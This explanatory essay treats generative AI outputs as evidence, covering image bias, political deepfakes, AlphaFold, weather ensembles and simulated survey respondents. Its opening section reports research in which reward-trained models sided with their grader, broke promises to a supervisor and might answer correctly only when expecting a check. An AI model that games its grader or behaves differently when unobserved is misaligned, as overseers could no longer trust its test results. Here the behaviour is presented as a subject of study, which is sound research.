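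Højmark and colleagues looked for something closer to a goal. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader (the process that scores its outputs) and acts on its representation of what the grader rewards. A model can earn high rewards without being reward-seeking, as a student can do well on an exam without thinking about the examiner. The two kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants.

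To tell them apart, the researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and style guides. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one programming style and users preferred the alternative, while in the other's these preferences were reversed. If each copy then wrote code in the style that its documents attributed to the grader, the grader's supposed preference was guiding it.

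The two preferences must conflict, because in earlier trials with only one stated preference, the models tended to infer that everyone else wanted the same thing. To check the method, the researchers trained three models: one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had learned to please.

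The researchers applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that rewarded capability and included no safety training. Across 14 programming tests, later versions sided with the grader more strongly, while their choices between users, leadership and a fictional EU law changed comparatively little. In another test, the model had to break a promise to a supervisor to complete its task. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if, according to its documents, the grader rewarded completing the task, and 9% of the time if the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. A separate model, gpt-oss-120b, shifted towards the grader's preferences by an average of 33 percentage points, and by 86 points after training in reward hacking.

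These results are good evidence that reward training can make a model's behaviour depend on what it has learned about its grader. The percentages don't apply to the version of o3 that OpenAI released, because the results mainly concern programming and the released version also had safety training. The invented documents may also have had side effects, since both sets made the early version keep its promise more often than before.

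Studies of a model's internal states provide similar evidence. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found that its model Claude Fable 5 has distinct internal states for tasks that are easier and harder to cheat on, and that suppressing its representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward. A teleosemantic account would predict this, because a state that tracks the grader helps the model earn reward.

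This may or may not amount to a goal of the model's own. Højmark and colleagues distinguish a model that treats the grader's approval as an end in itself from one that seeks approval for another reason, such as avoiding later changes to its weights, but their method can't tell the two apart. They add that a model may attend to graders in programming tasks but not in ordinary conversation. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make such traits more common.

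The distinction affects how far a reader can rely on a model's test results. If training has only made the answer "open" more likely, a test on days when the bridge is closed will reveal the bias. A reward-seeking model may answer that test correctly because it predicts that a grader will check the bridge, but give a driver the more welcome answer when it predicts no check.

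## Reading generated text and pictures in everyday use

In February 2024, users who asked Google's chatbot Gemini for a picture of a pope received realistic images of popes who were women or people of colour. CNN's *Google halts AI tool's ability to produce images of people after backlash* describes a test in which this prompt produced a man and a woman, neither of them white. The Verge reported that a request for a German soldier of 1943 also produced people of colour. Google soon stopped Gemini from generating images of people. NPR (2024) quotes a note in which Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff "we got it wrong".

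Raghavan (2024), writing for Google in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, explained that the company had tuned Gemini to show a range of people because someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog may not want to see only one ethnicity. The tuning didn't account for requests where a range makes no sense. Fortune (2024) reported that Jack Krawczyk, who led the product, told users that Google designed the image generator to reflect its "global user base" and would keep doing so for open-ended prompts.

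Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures* describes how a chatbot can produce such a range. The chatbot rewrites the user's prompt before passing it to the image generator, as ChatGPT had already done with DALL-E 3. If Gemini added "Indian woman" to a request for a pope, the image generator may have carried out the request it received correctly. Raghavan's post mentions hallucinations as a known problem, but an error caused by an added instruction is not a hallucination in the usual sense.

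### Popes who never existed

Stalder holds that generated content doesn't represent an external world. He argues that a picture of a smiling old white man as pope would have been no more historically accurate than the pictures of female popes. He is right in one sense, because none of these pictures shows a real person.

A sentence about a pope can leave out his age and the shape of his nose, but a realistic picture can't. In *What Do AI-Generated Images Want?*, Wasielewski (2025) argues that generated pictures are fundamentally abstract, although they look like concrete reality. The generator has to draw a particular nose even though the prompt was about no particular person, so it would be a mistake to read the nose as information about anybody.

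But a picture can be accurate about a kind of thing without showing a particular one, as a diagram of the human heart can. A teacher might use a picture of a pope this way to illustrate a lesson on the history of the papacy. Historians broadly agree that there has never been a female pope, as Stalder notes, so a picture of a man would be accurate on this point and a picture of a woman would not. Neither picture would be wrong for a novelist who wants a pope from the twenty-third century.

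Google seems to have accepted such a standard. Raghavan wrote that people who ask for a particular historical or cultural context should get a picture that accurately reflects the request. So accuracy was part of Google's aim, at least for some prompts.

A set of generated outputs can be inaccurate even if no single output is. Town planners might try out a bus timetable on a thousand invented residents. If nine hundred of them are over eighty, the group misrepresents the real town. If someone generates a hundred pictures of popes to show what popes have been like and half of them are women, the set overstates the share of women by fifty percentage points.

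A woodcut in a 1539 edition of Boccaccio's book on famous women shows a female pope, and Stalder thinks Gemini's training data probably included pictures like it. A small share of women in the same set would then be accurate about pictures of popes, though not about popes. Half would be far too many for either, and would mainly be evidence of Google's decision to show a range of people.

### A picture as a chart of its dataset

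Eryk Salvaggio's *How to Read an AI Image* (2023) describes a method for using generated pictures as evidence about their training data. Salvaggio treats each picture as an infographic about the dataset, but one without labelled axes, so the reader has to work out what it measures.

The method starts with one picture that catches the reader's eye. The reader describes it plainly, generates more from the same prompt, and notes what recurs, what is missing and what looks distorted. Features that appear often and look right suggest that many training pictures contained them. Gaps and distortions suggest that such pictures were scarce, or that the generator's maker restricted them. The reader then looks at the training data, if possible, and uses the findings to explain the first picture.

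Salvaggio tried this on StyleGAN2, which generates faces. He noticed that it distorted the faces of Black women more than others, and guessed that the training data contained few of them. According to Cybernetic Forests' *How to Read an AI Image*, an updated version of the article on his website, Black women appeared in less than 3% of the training pictures and white women in nearly a quarter, which confirmed his guess. This is good evidence that outputs can carry information about training data, because the outputs suggested a fact about the dataset that he could check by counting. The information was in how well the generator drew certain faces, which a count of the generated faces would have missed.

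The number of pictures matters too. Salvaggio suggests starting with nine, which fit in a grid, and has sometimes made more than a hundred. If nine random pictures all show couples of a man and a woman, the generator's true rate for such couples could still be as low as 72%, because at that rate nine in a row would turn up in about one trial in twenty. Salvaggio deliberately picks his first nine because they seem notable, so they aren't a random sample, and only later repeats the exercise with whatever the prompt produces. In 2023 the news site Rest of World applied his method with 3,000 pictures for each prompt to study how image generators stereotype people. A random sample of that size estimates a share near one half to within about two percentage points.

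### Separating the data from the maker's rules

For his other case, Salvaggio asked DALL-E 2 for photographs of humans kissing. Every couple in his sample was a man and a woman, only one couple was multiracial, and no couple's lips met convincingly. OpenAI had not published DALL-E 2's training data, so he searched LAION, a public collection that the makers of Stable Diffusion used. A search for "kissing" returned almost exclusively women kissing women, which he attributes to the amount of pornography on the web. If DALL-E 2 had simply followed data like these, it should have produced many pictures of women kissing each other.

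Salvaggio looked for a rule behind the outputs by comparing two prompts that differed in one word. In 2023, DALL-E 2 drew two men kissing, but a request for two women kissing brought a warning about explicit content. OpenAI had removed pornographic pictures from its training data, and Salvaggio suspected that the filter had also removed harmless pictures of women kissing.

The paired prompts are convincing evidence of a rule about what users could request, but weaker evidence about why the original pictures contained only couples of a man and a woman. When Salvaggio searched LAION for "photograph of humans kissing", which is closer to his prompt, he found stock photographs of actors. If most of those photographs showed men kissing women, the data could explain the result without a filter. The answer depends on which training pictures one compares the outputs with, and LAION is only a stand-in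 for the data OpenAI used.

After he published his findings, OpenAI began adding words such as "gay" or "Asian" to users' prompts without telling them, and requests for pictures of humans kissing then produced a variety of couples. Someone who didn't know about the added words might have inferred that OpenAI had found more varied training pictures.

A fuller comparison could separate these influences. Suppose, for example, that half of all doctors are women and no popes are, and that a developer adds a rule that half of the people in generated pictures should be women.

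| Share of women | Doctors | Popes |
|---|---|---|
| In reality | 50% | 0% |
| In the training pictures | 30% | 1% |
| In generated pictures without the rule | 20% | 1% |
| In generated pictures with the rule | 50% | 50% |

Each step down a column shows the effect of one influence. For doctors, the selection of training pictures lowers the share by 20 points, the generator lowers it by another 10, and the rule raises it by 30. The generator can lower the share because it steers towards what is typical for a prompt, which may make an uncommon kind of picture even rarer. For popes, the rule accounts for 49 of the 50 points.

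With the rule, the pictures of doctors match reality exactly, but viewers can no longer learn anything about the training pictures from them. The same rule makes the pictures of popes wrong, much as Raghavan described. A developer who tests such a rule only on prompts like "a doctor" would miss this error.

Outsiders can usually measure the last row and can often find the first in official statistics. The rows between them are harder to fill in, because many companies keep their training data secret and don't let users switch the rules off. Even LAION had gone offline by the time Salvaggio updated his article in August 2024. Comparing outputs from before and after a known change in the rules, as with DALL-E 2, can partly make up for the missing rows.

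Some rules also affect outputs by changing the training data. OpenAI found that its first filter for sexual content had reduced the number of women in generated pictures generally, and adjusted the filter. An outsider who saw only the filtered training pictures would have wrongly attributed the shortage of women to the web.

The first row also involves a choice. "A doctor" might mean a doctor in one country, in the whole world or in 1950, and these groups contain different shares of women. A claim that a set of pictures is biased is incomplete without the group that the pictures should match. Krawczyk's answer, Gemini's users, is reasonable for pictures of a person walking a dog.

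### Pictures made to win votes

Political advertisements are made to persuade, so they should fit the view that generated content serves a purpose and describes nothing. Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements in the November 2026 US midterm elections, over 3,000 times as much as in 2024, according to Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026).

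By 11 October, the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, had found 220 campaign videos made at least partly with AI, more than 70% of which did not disclose its use (Rogelberg, 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*).

The true share without disclosure may well be higher. For an earlier count, reported in Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026), researchers followed news reports, looked for suspicious visuals and searched for advertisements with an AI disclaimer. Advertisements without a disclaimer are harder to find this way, particularly if the AI-made part looks ordinary. The researchers call their count an underestimate.

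Rogelberg notes that campaigns use AI for anything from a stock shot of a handshake to a candidate's likeness. A generated handshake that fills three seconds shows nobody in particular, so it makes little sense to call it false. In the Texas Senate race, by contrast, the Republican Ken Paxton ran an advertisement in which an AI-generated version of his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, wrote in a Bible with a crayon and delivered a monologue on God and gender that the real Talarico never gave. Talarico replied that his opponents were "lying about a candidate in this race".

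The advertisement had a purpose, but it also misrepresented its target by attributing to him words he had not said. Stalder comes close to conceding that an output with a purpose can also be about something when he compares generated pictures of the past to propaganda, which he says usually has little to do with historical truth. Propaganda has to be about something in order to depart from the truth.

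Invented scenes can mislead in different ways. *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (Washington Examiner, 2026) describes another advertisement, in which a fake Talarico in a dress sang a parody of "Favorite Things". Few viewers would have taken this for a real performance, but viewers might still have believed what the lyrics implied about his views. A viewer therefore has to check whether the implied claim is true as well as whether the event took place.

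*AI Restrictions in Political Ads* reports that more than 30 US states had passed some law on AI-generated media in political advertising by June 2026, and that the most common kind requires a disclaimer. The label tells viewers how the video was made. It would be the same for the handshake and the monologue, and an honest animation of a candidate's actual speech might need one too. Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan project, warned that voters may recognise an advertisement as AI-made and still be influenced by its misinformation. He also worried that some would stop believing anything and so dismiss genuine recordings.

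It is easier to establish that the generated video of Talarico delivering the monologue was false than to judge whether these advertisements served their makers' aim. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reported that the advertisements had not swayed voters, and Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates, won his race. His victory alone doesn't show that the fakes had no effect, since he might have won by more without them.

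### One answer and four ways to read it

A voter can ask whether Talarico made a speech, but it is less clear what kind of thing a chatbot's answer is. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, by the philosophers Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye, gives the example of a chatbot that is asked whether any mammals can fly and replies, "Yes, a bat is a mammal and it has the ability to fly." The answer is true, but what a reader should check before relying on it depends on whether she treats it as testimony, fiction, meaningless marks or an instrument reading.

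#### Testimony

If a zoologist gives this answer, the listener relies on her word. *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, an essay about the models of 2025, describes what this reliance involves. Someone who asserts something implies that she believes it for good reason, stakes some of her reputation on it and is open to questions. Listeners keep track of how often she has been right and trust her accordingly. They can also find out where she learned it. If Carol calls Alice a liar and Bob calls her a cheat, but both got their story from Eve, their accusations count as only one.

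The essay argues that no one vouches for a chatbot's text in this way. A user can ask the chatbot how it knows about bats, but the reply is more generated text, and no zoologist has to defend it or change her mind. A reader who takes the sentence about bats as testimony should therefore look for a person or organisation that vouches for it. If a museum has checked the answer and put it on its website, the museum's reputation is at stake, regardless of who or what wrote it.

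A company can take some responsibility for its product. Google apologised for Gemini's pictures of popes, and it can lose customers if it repeats such mistakes. But Raghavan also warns in his post that Gemini "may not always be reliable" and recommends Google Search for facts about current events. Google therefore takes limited responsibility for Gemini, much as a manufacturer does under a warranty with exclusions, but doesn't vouch for each statement as a witness would.

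The example of Alice also applies when several chatbots give the same answer. If three of them give the same wrong date for a battle, they may all have learned it from copies of one web page. A reader who counts them as three independent sources makes the same mistake that Alice's neighbours would make if they forgot about Eve.

#### Fiction

Ruyant regards a chat as a kind of fiction, in which the model produces imaginary examples of appropriate text. On this view, the helpful assistant who knows about bats is a character. A reader should first find out what sort of story the chat is, but the provider's hidden instructions may contain premises she can't see.

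Statements in fiction can be true outside it. A crime novel whose author did the research may describe the streets of Edinburgh accurately enough for a tourist to find her way. A reader's comment on the essay about testimony describes a role-playing game in which the players, speaking as magical characters, used real reasoning to work out a logic puzzle together.

The reader therefore has to check whether the sentence about bats is also true outside the story, for instance in an encyclopedia. Reading the output as fiction gives her little help in deciding which sentences to check. Novelists usually invent people more freely than capital cities, and readers know roughly which details to expect to be invented. But chatbots invent plausible references and dates in the middle of factual answers, where no genre convention would lead a reader to expect it.

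#### Marks without meaning

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that the word "bat" in a language model's answer means neither the animal nor the sports equipment. When a person uses the word, her intention determines which one she means, and they hold that a language model has no such intentions. They compare its output to an ant's trail that happens to look like an English sentence. People read the trail by pretending that a competent speaker wrote it, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye call the result "ersatz meaning".

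On their account, the answer can still teach someone that bats fly. The reader picks the interpretation that fits the question and is most likely to add to her knowledge, which here is that "bats" means the animals. So she should check how she is interpreting the words before she checks whether they are true.

The risk of this advice is that a reader looking for the interpretation that makes an answer useful may settle on one that makes it true, and overlook a mistake. Suppose a town has two bridges, a driver asks about the northern one, and the chatbot replies that "the bridge" is open. If only the southern bridge is open, a generous reader could treat the answer as true by taking it to be about that one, and would then drive to the wrong place. It is safer to fix the interpretation from the question and not change it afterwards. The requirement that the answer be relevant to the question,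 which Hattiangadi and Schoubye also use, supports this approach.

One objection to their view is that a language model is like a photocopier, whose copies have meaning although the machine intends nothing. They reply that a photocopy keeps the meaning of a particular text that somebody wrote, while a language model doesn't preserve its inputs in that way. But a model sometimes reproduces a memorized page of a novel almost word for word. By the standard in their reply, that page should keep its author's meaning, so not all outputs can be meaningless.

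They also imagine a community whose texts show exactly the same patterns as English texts but whose words mean different things. A model trained on those texts would have the same weights and give the same outputs as one trained on English texts, so they conclude that its outputs don't depend on what the words mean. The mercury in a thermometer would also stand at the same height if people had numbered the scale differently, but it still shows the temperature to anyone who knows the scale.

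#### An instrument

Users of a thermometer ask what it responds to, how accurate it has been and whether they are using it under suitable conditions, not what it believes. In Cybernetic Forests' *The Hypothetical Image*, Salvaggio comes close to treating chatbots as instruments of this kind. He denies that they answer questions and describes their replies as summaries of the data most often associated with the words in the question. On this view, a chatbot asked about flying mammals would measure what people have written about them.

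Salvaggio also compares such a reply to an insurer's bet, based on records of earlier voyages, on a ship that is still at sea. This comparison supports a stronger conclusion than his. The bet is still about this ship, and the insurer loses money if it sinks. An extrapolation from data can likewise be about bats, if there is some reason to expect that what people have written about bats is accurate.

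A reader who treats the answer about bats as a reading should check the chatbot's record on similar questions. She can also test what the answer depends on by asking whether any living reptiles can fly under their own power. The correct answer is no, so if the chatbot again says yes, it may just tend to agree with whatever the question suggests. She could also ask about bats in a sceptical tone. If the answer changes, it depends on something other than the animals.

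This reading is the most useful for someone who relies on a chatbot regularly, because she can collect the evidence it requires without settling whether the words have meaning or a speaker. But developers can change a chatbot's weights, hidden instructions or filters at any time, often without telling users, whereas a thermometer's maker states its range and doesn't alter the scale overnight. Salvaggio found that DALL-E 2's pictures of people sometimes shifted from one day to the next. A reader who tested a chatbot on zoology in the spring may be using a different instrument by the autumn, even if its name is the same.

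## Reading generated outputs as evidence in science and surveys

Biologists and weather forecasters also use generative models as instruments, and they can usually check the outputs more thoroughly than a chatbot's user can. In *From Hallucination to Reliability*, the philosopher Charles Rathkopf (2026) asks how scientists can learn from models that will always produce some hallucinations. He answers that they rely on a whole workflow, in which they use other knowledge to catch or limit the model's errors.

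### What an output represents

Rathkopf holds that an output resembles the training data without representing them. A generated protein structure looks like the structures in the training set, but a biologist reads it as the shape of one particular protein and draws conclusions about that protein. In his view, this practice makes the structure a representation of the protein. Like Ruyant, he appeals to norms of use, but under the norms of biology the structure represents a protein, not files of protein data.

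If an output's use determines what it represents, it can also represent the training data. Salvaggio used distorted faces to find out what StyleGAN2's training pictures lacked, so in that use the faces represented the dataset. Rathkopf's claim fits the usual case in science, where researchers use data only to learn about something else.

On his definition, an output is a hallucination if it meets three conditions:

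1. It misrepresents its target when people read it by the usual conventions for outputs of its kind.
2. Nobody introduced the misrepresentation on purpose. This excludes idealizations such as a frictionless surface, which scientists use deliberately and allow for.
3. The model's generative activity produced the error, as in the usual sense of the word.

A website of generated cat photographs illustrates the first condition. By convention, a photograph shows a particular animal, and these cats don't exist. Stalder thinks such a picture can't be inaccurate because it doesn't come from a real scene. Rathkopf thinks it is inaccurate precisely because the cat doesn't exist, if people read the picture as a photograph. A hallucination need not mislead anyone, however, since a visitor who knows how the site works can still learn from it what cats look like.

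Rathkopf contrasts his definition with one by Aithal and colleagues, who studied small diffusion models. They count an output x as a hallucination if its density under the training distribution is very low, q(x) ≤ ε. Such outputs arise because networks learn a smoothed version of the distribution and so blend distinct kinds of example, producing, for instance, a hand halfway between two poses. Their filter removed 95% of these outputs and kept most of the others.

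That works in an experiment where the researchers made the data and know every genuine case. In research where the genuine cases aren't all known, an output unlike the training data may be an error or a discovery, and the filter would discard both. AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the structures of molecules, correctly placed a small molecule in a protein complex with a fold that was new at the time. A strict enough distance test could have discarded that prediction. The test could also let errors through, since a false structure may look just like the true structures of other proteins.

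### AlphaFold and the shapes of proteins

Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs released AlphaFold 3 in 2024. It takes the sequence of a protein and any molecules that bind to it, and outputs a position for every atom. Like many image generators, it uses diffusion. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) reports that the fine detail of each sample is sharp even where the network is uncertain about the positions.

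AlphaFold 3 sometimes wrongly predicts a compact fold for disordered regions, which are stretches of protein without a stable shape. It has to output a position for every atom, even where a chatbot could decline to answer.

The developers reduced these hallucinations by also training the model on structures from an earlier AlphaFold model, in which disordered regions appear as long, loose loops. A loop isn't an accurate picture of a region that keeps changing shape either, but biologists can recognise it as a sign of disorder.

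Other knowledge helps to choose among the outputs. In the standard set-up, AlphaFold 3 generates 25 candidates and ranks them, penalising those whose atoms overlap and favouring those that expose more of their surface to the surrounding liquid, as disordered regions tend to do. A separate part of the network, trained on the differences between generated and experimentally measured structures, estimates how accurate each part of the top candidate is. Abramson and colleagues report that hallucinated regions typically get very low confidence scores, so a biologist can rely on the confident parts and ignore the rest.

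AlphaFold 3 was tested on structures that other scientists had published after its training data ended. On 428 proteins with a small molecule attached, it greatly outperformed standard software, even though that software received information from the solved structure. But 4.4% of the predictions violated chirality, which means that part of a molecule came out as its mirror image, even though the input included a correct reference structure and the ranking penalised such errors. Results also varied with the kind of molecule. For sugars attached to proteins, the model placed 46.1% of single units and 42.1% of longer chains within 0.2 nanometres of their measured positions.

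Some predicted structures pass every physical check and are still wrong. Proteins called E3 ubiquitin ligases are open on their own and have been seen closed only with a molecule bound to them, but AlphaFold 3 predicts a closed shape, with no overlapping atoms, in both cases. Drawing more samples doesn't help, because their spread does not match the range of shapes a protein takes in solution. *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, published in June 2026, reports that confidence scores also failed when researchers deliberately altered protein sequences.

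A claim about a new protein's shape therefore depends on the measured structures on which the confidence score is based, and on the protein being similar enough to them.

### SEEDS and the weather

Small differences in today's weather can grow into large ones within days, so forecasters run many simulations from slightly different starting points. The US system runs 31, which is too few for rare events. If an event has probability p and an ensemble has N independent members, the typical relative error in the estimated probability is

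√((1 − p) / (pN))

For an event with a 1% chance, that is about 179% with 31 members and 10% with 10,000.

*Generative emulation of weather forecast ensembles with diffusion models* (Li, Carver and colleagues, 2024) describes SEEDS, a Google system that takes two of the 31 simulations and generates hundreds or thousands more. Each output is a global map of eight quantities, such as pressure and temperature. A batch of 512 takes less than three minutes.

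A single map shows what the weather might be rather than what it will be. Rathkopf argues that it can still misrepresent the weather by showing something impossible. For example, warm air takes up more height than cold air, so a layer's temperature constrains the distance between its upper and lower pressure levels. A map could show a temperature and a height that are each plausible but can't occur together. Li and colleagues found realistic spatial patterns and correlations in the generated maps, but they concede that hallucinations in individual samples "cannot be ruled out".

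SEEDS has no filter like AlphaFold's ranking, but its users look at the whole ensemble, so one impossible map among 512 changes any probability by at most 0.2 percentage points. If 51 maps contain the same impossible storm, though, the forecast chance of a storm may be ten points too high. An impossible map could also mislead someone who plans a ship's route from that map alone, and Li and colleagues want realistic maps partly for this use.

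Even if every map is possible, 30 rainy maps out of 100 don't by themselves mean a 30% chance of rain. The maps are products of a model and not a random sample of future days. The percentage needs a track record, much as the 70% of bridge notices needed a posting rule. Li and colleagues trained SEEDS on forecasts from 2000 to 2019 and tested it on the whole of 2022. For extreme events they used the Brier score, the average of

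(f − o)²

where f is the share of maps that show the event and o is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better.

The basic version of SEEDS was slightly less accurate overall than the full 31-member system but slightly better at predicting extreme events. Another version, which also learned from reconstructions of past weather, was noticeably better at predicting temperatures near the ground and about as good on pressure and wind. Generating more maps could not have produced this improvement, because it reduces sampling error but not a bias that all the maps share.

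A week before the heatwave of July 2022, none of the 31 simulations predicted temperatures near Lisbon as high as those that occurred, while the generated ensembles included such temperatures. This is weak evidence on its own, since a system that always predicted some chance of extreme heat would also have succeeded, but the scores for the whole year penalise such false alarms. *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning* reports that GenCast, a later diffusion model, is more accurate than the leading operational ensemble.

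These precautions matter even though scientists can test a protein structure in the laboratory or compare a forecast with the weather that follows. Someone who has to decide today whether to open a cooling centre needs a reason to trust the forecast before its date arrives. Rathkopf adds that a good record supports the next forecast only if conditions resemble past ones in the ways that affect accuracy, and judging that takes knowledge of the atmosphere.

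### Simulated survey respondents

Social scientists have tried to use language models in place of people who answer surveys. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, called the method silicon sampling. They gave GPT-3 thousands of short first-person descriptions based on real participants in US surveys, including details such as age, race and party, and had it continue with an answer. The share of people who give an answer A is then

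P(A) = Σ P(A | B) · P(B)

where B stands for a background. The researchers took P(B), the mix of backgrounds, from a representative survey, because the people who write on the web are not representative. P(A | B), how people with a given background answer, still came from the model.

In one test, GPT-3 and real people each listed four words to describe Democrats or Republicans. Other participants judged 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's lists to be written by people. In Rathkopf's terms, this is evidence of resemblance. Even if a list sounds like a typical Republican's, we can't tell from that how many Republicans would write it.

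#### Right answers from the wrong people

A simulated sample can match the real totals on every question and still combine the answers in ways that real people don't. Suppose half of a town supports a bridge toll, and the same half supports a new bus lane. A model that generates each answer independently gets both totals right, but about half of its simulated respondents support one and oppose the other, which nobody in the town does.

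Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, tested six language models for this kind of error. They used 100 questions from the World Values Survey, with 2,594 US respondents, and 100 from the 2024 American National Election Studies, with 5,453. For each real person, they measured the distance to the generated respondent with the most similar answers. The score is the 95th percentile of these distances divided by the same figure for distances between real people. A score of 1 means the generated sample covers the population as well as another human sample would, and higher scores are worse.

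| Source of the respondents | World Values Survey | Election survey |
|---|---|---|
| Another sample of real people | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Statistical model of answer shares and links between pairs of questions | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Answer shares only, each question independent | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Six language models | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |
| Six language models, with answer shares corrected | 1.13–1.15 | 1.18–1.23 |

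All six language models did worse than a program that ignored any connections between answers. The comparison favors the statistical methods because they used the real answers and the language models didn't. But even with their answer shares corrected, the language models did worse than the method that also captured links between questions.

The models failed in different ways. Llama 3.3 70B's respondents clustered around typical answer sets, while some other models produced combinations of answers far from any real person's. Generating more respondents improved results slowly, and three models still scored above 1 with 10,000 per group, compared with 100 real people. Two more powerful models did slightly better than independent answers on the election survey, but no setting beat the statistical model with linked questions.

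#### Too little variation

Other studies have found related problems. *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?* (2025) used a task in which people list words that begin with a given letter. Many of the 34 models tested produced plausible averages, but none reproduced the full range of human performance, and even pooling several models did not. Post-training often reduces variety, which may contribute to this. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) cites results in which averages were fairly accurate, but there was too little variation and the regression coefficients, which measure how strongly one thing predicts another, were substantially different. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) describes a benchmark in which language models overstated how strongly people's demographic identity predicts their attitudes.

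On Parker's view that a model's adequacy depends on its purpose, such a sample might be good enough to estimate average support for a toll but not to find out whether older people oppose it more. Too little variation can also cause problems in a pilot study. *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026) proposes using simulated answers to pilot a questionnaire, but not in the final data. Researchers run pilots partly to work out how many people to survey. That number grows with the square of the standard deviation, so if simulated answers have half the standard deviation of real ones, the researchers will recruit only a quarter of the people they need.

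#### New questions

Matching an old survey is a weaker test than it looks, because the survey's results may be in the model's training text. *Can large language models predict public perceptions of support for climate action* checked for this across 125 countries by altering the information in the prompt. The average error was 5.4 percentage points for Claude, 6.7 for Llama, 13.2 for GPT and 15.5 for Gemini. An error of 13 points could make a minority look like a majority. When the researchers reversed the figures for people's own willingness to act, all four errors rose, by between 0.8 and 5.3 points, so the models were using the prompt and not only recalling facts about each country.

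*What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) expresses such errors as a number of real people. For a yes-or-no question with a true share p, a model that misses by e is about as informative as a random sample of

p(1 − p) / e²

people. With p at 50%, an error of 10 points is worth 25 people, even if the model has simulated 10,000. Adding other models helps less than one might expect, because their errors overlap.

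The same study found that frontier models improved substantially when they received real answers from the survey in question, so on a new topic they lack information that respondents can supply. Detailed information about individuals also helps. *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction* describes a project that based simulated people on two-hour interviews with 1,052 individuals. The simulations were 85% as accurate at matching participants' answers as the participants themselves were at reproducing them two weeks later. For example, if a participant repeated 80% of her answers, a simulation with that relative accuracy would match 68% of her answers.

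### Why a matching pattern doesn't predict an intervention

Some researchers also let many simulated people interact, for instance to see whether a change to a social network would reduce polarization. Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026) warn in *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* that a simulation can reproduce polarization without containing its real causes.

Suppose 80% of replies on two simulated networks go to people who agree with the writer. On one network, an algorithm brings like-minded users together, while on the other, users seek each other out. The outputs look the same, but switching off the algorithm lowers the 80% only where the algorithm caused it. If the simulated users are language models, the 80% could also arise because the prompt told them to be partisan. Similarly, the network in the orbit experiment predicted planets' positions almost perfectly but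 still got the forces wrong.

Zhao and colleagues grade simulations by what their makers commit to. A level 0 simulation has no defined target, while a level 1 simulation reproduces a defined pattern. Level 2 adds a hypothesis about which parts of the simulation stand for which real causes, and level 3 adds evidence for that hypothesis, such as survey data on users' views or a test that removes the algorithm. Predicting the effects of an untried intervention requires at least level 2, because those effects depend on what causes what. Yet Zhao and colleagues cite a review in which 22 of 35 papers relied mainly on whether the output seemed believable.

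*Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) offers strong evidence on the other side. The researchers collected 70 US survey experiments with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. They had GPT-4 simulate the participants' responses, then compared the simulated groups to predict each effect. In an earlier version, Hewitt and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and actual effects, and found GPT-4's predictions at least as accurate as those of human forecasters. Many of the experiments were published after GPT-4's training data ended, so it can't have memorized all the results.

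These experiments were interventions, and researchers used GPT-4 to predict their results without identifying a mechanism inside it. This fits the view of Zhao and colleagues, who allow that comparison with real outcomes may be enough where researchers can make it. The record lends support to predictions about similar experiments, in which people read something and answer questions, but much less to predictions about redesigning a social network. A high correlation also doesn't guarantee that the predicted effects are the right size, because predictions that were all double the true effects would correlate perfectly with them. Interactions, in which one factor changes the effect of another, are harder to predict than main effects. According to *The AI interviewer*, Cui and colleagues used GPT-4 to repeat 154 psychology experiments and recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the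 interactions.

### What can check the output

| Output | Outside check | Where the check is weak or missing |
|---|---|---|
| Protein structure | Measured structures, rules of chemistry | Proteins that change shape, artificial sequences |
| Weather ensemble | Each day's weather, laws of physics | Very rare events, the climate decades ahead |
| Survey answers | Real people's answers | New questions, groups that are hard to recruit |
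| Effect of an intervention | An experiment | Interventions nobody has tried |

When measurements are missing, biologists and forecasters can still reject some outputs as impossible. Li and colleagues suggest using their method for climate projections. Nobody can compare a projection for 2080 with observed weather yet, but researchers can already reject a map that violates the laws of physics. Opinions have few such constraints. A generated respondent who wants lower taxes, more public spending and no debt may be inconsistent, but many real people are too, so researchers can't discard that response without first finding out how common this combination of views is.

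Rathkopf concludes that where mature knowledge of the target is lacking, it may be impossible to build a reliable workflow. Surveys are an awkward case because the missing knowledge is usually what the survey was supposed to provide. Van Loon and Kanopka (2026) therefore recommend using predictions alongside human answers in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, which describes silicon sampling as sometimes accurate but unreliable. The simplest version of this idea is

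estimate = average prediction for everyone + average of (real answer − prediction) for the people asked

Suppose a model predicts that 60% of a town's residents support a toll. Researchers ask a random sample of 400 residents, and 45% support it. The model had predicted 57% for those same people, so it overestimated support in the sample by 12 points. Subtracting 12 points from 60% gives an estimate of 48% for the town.

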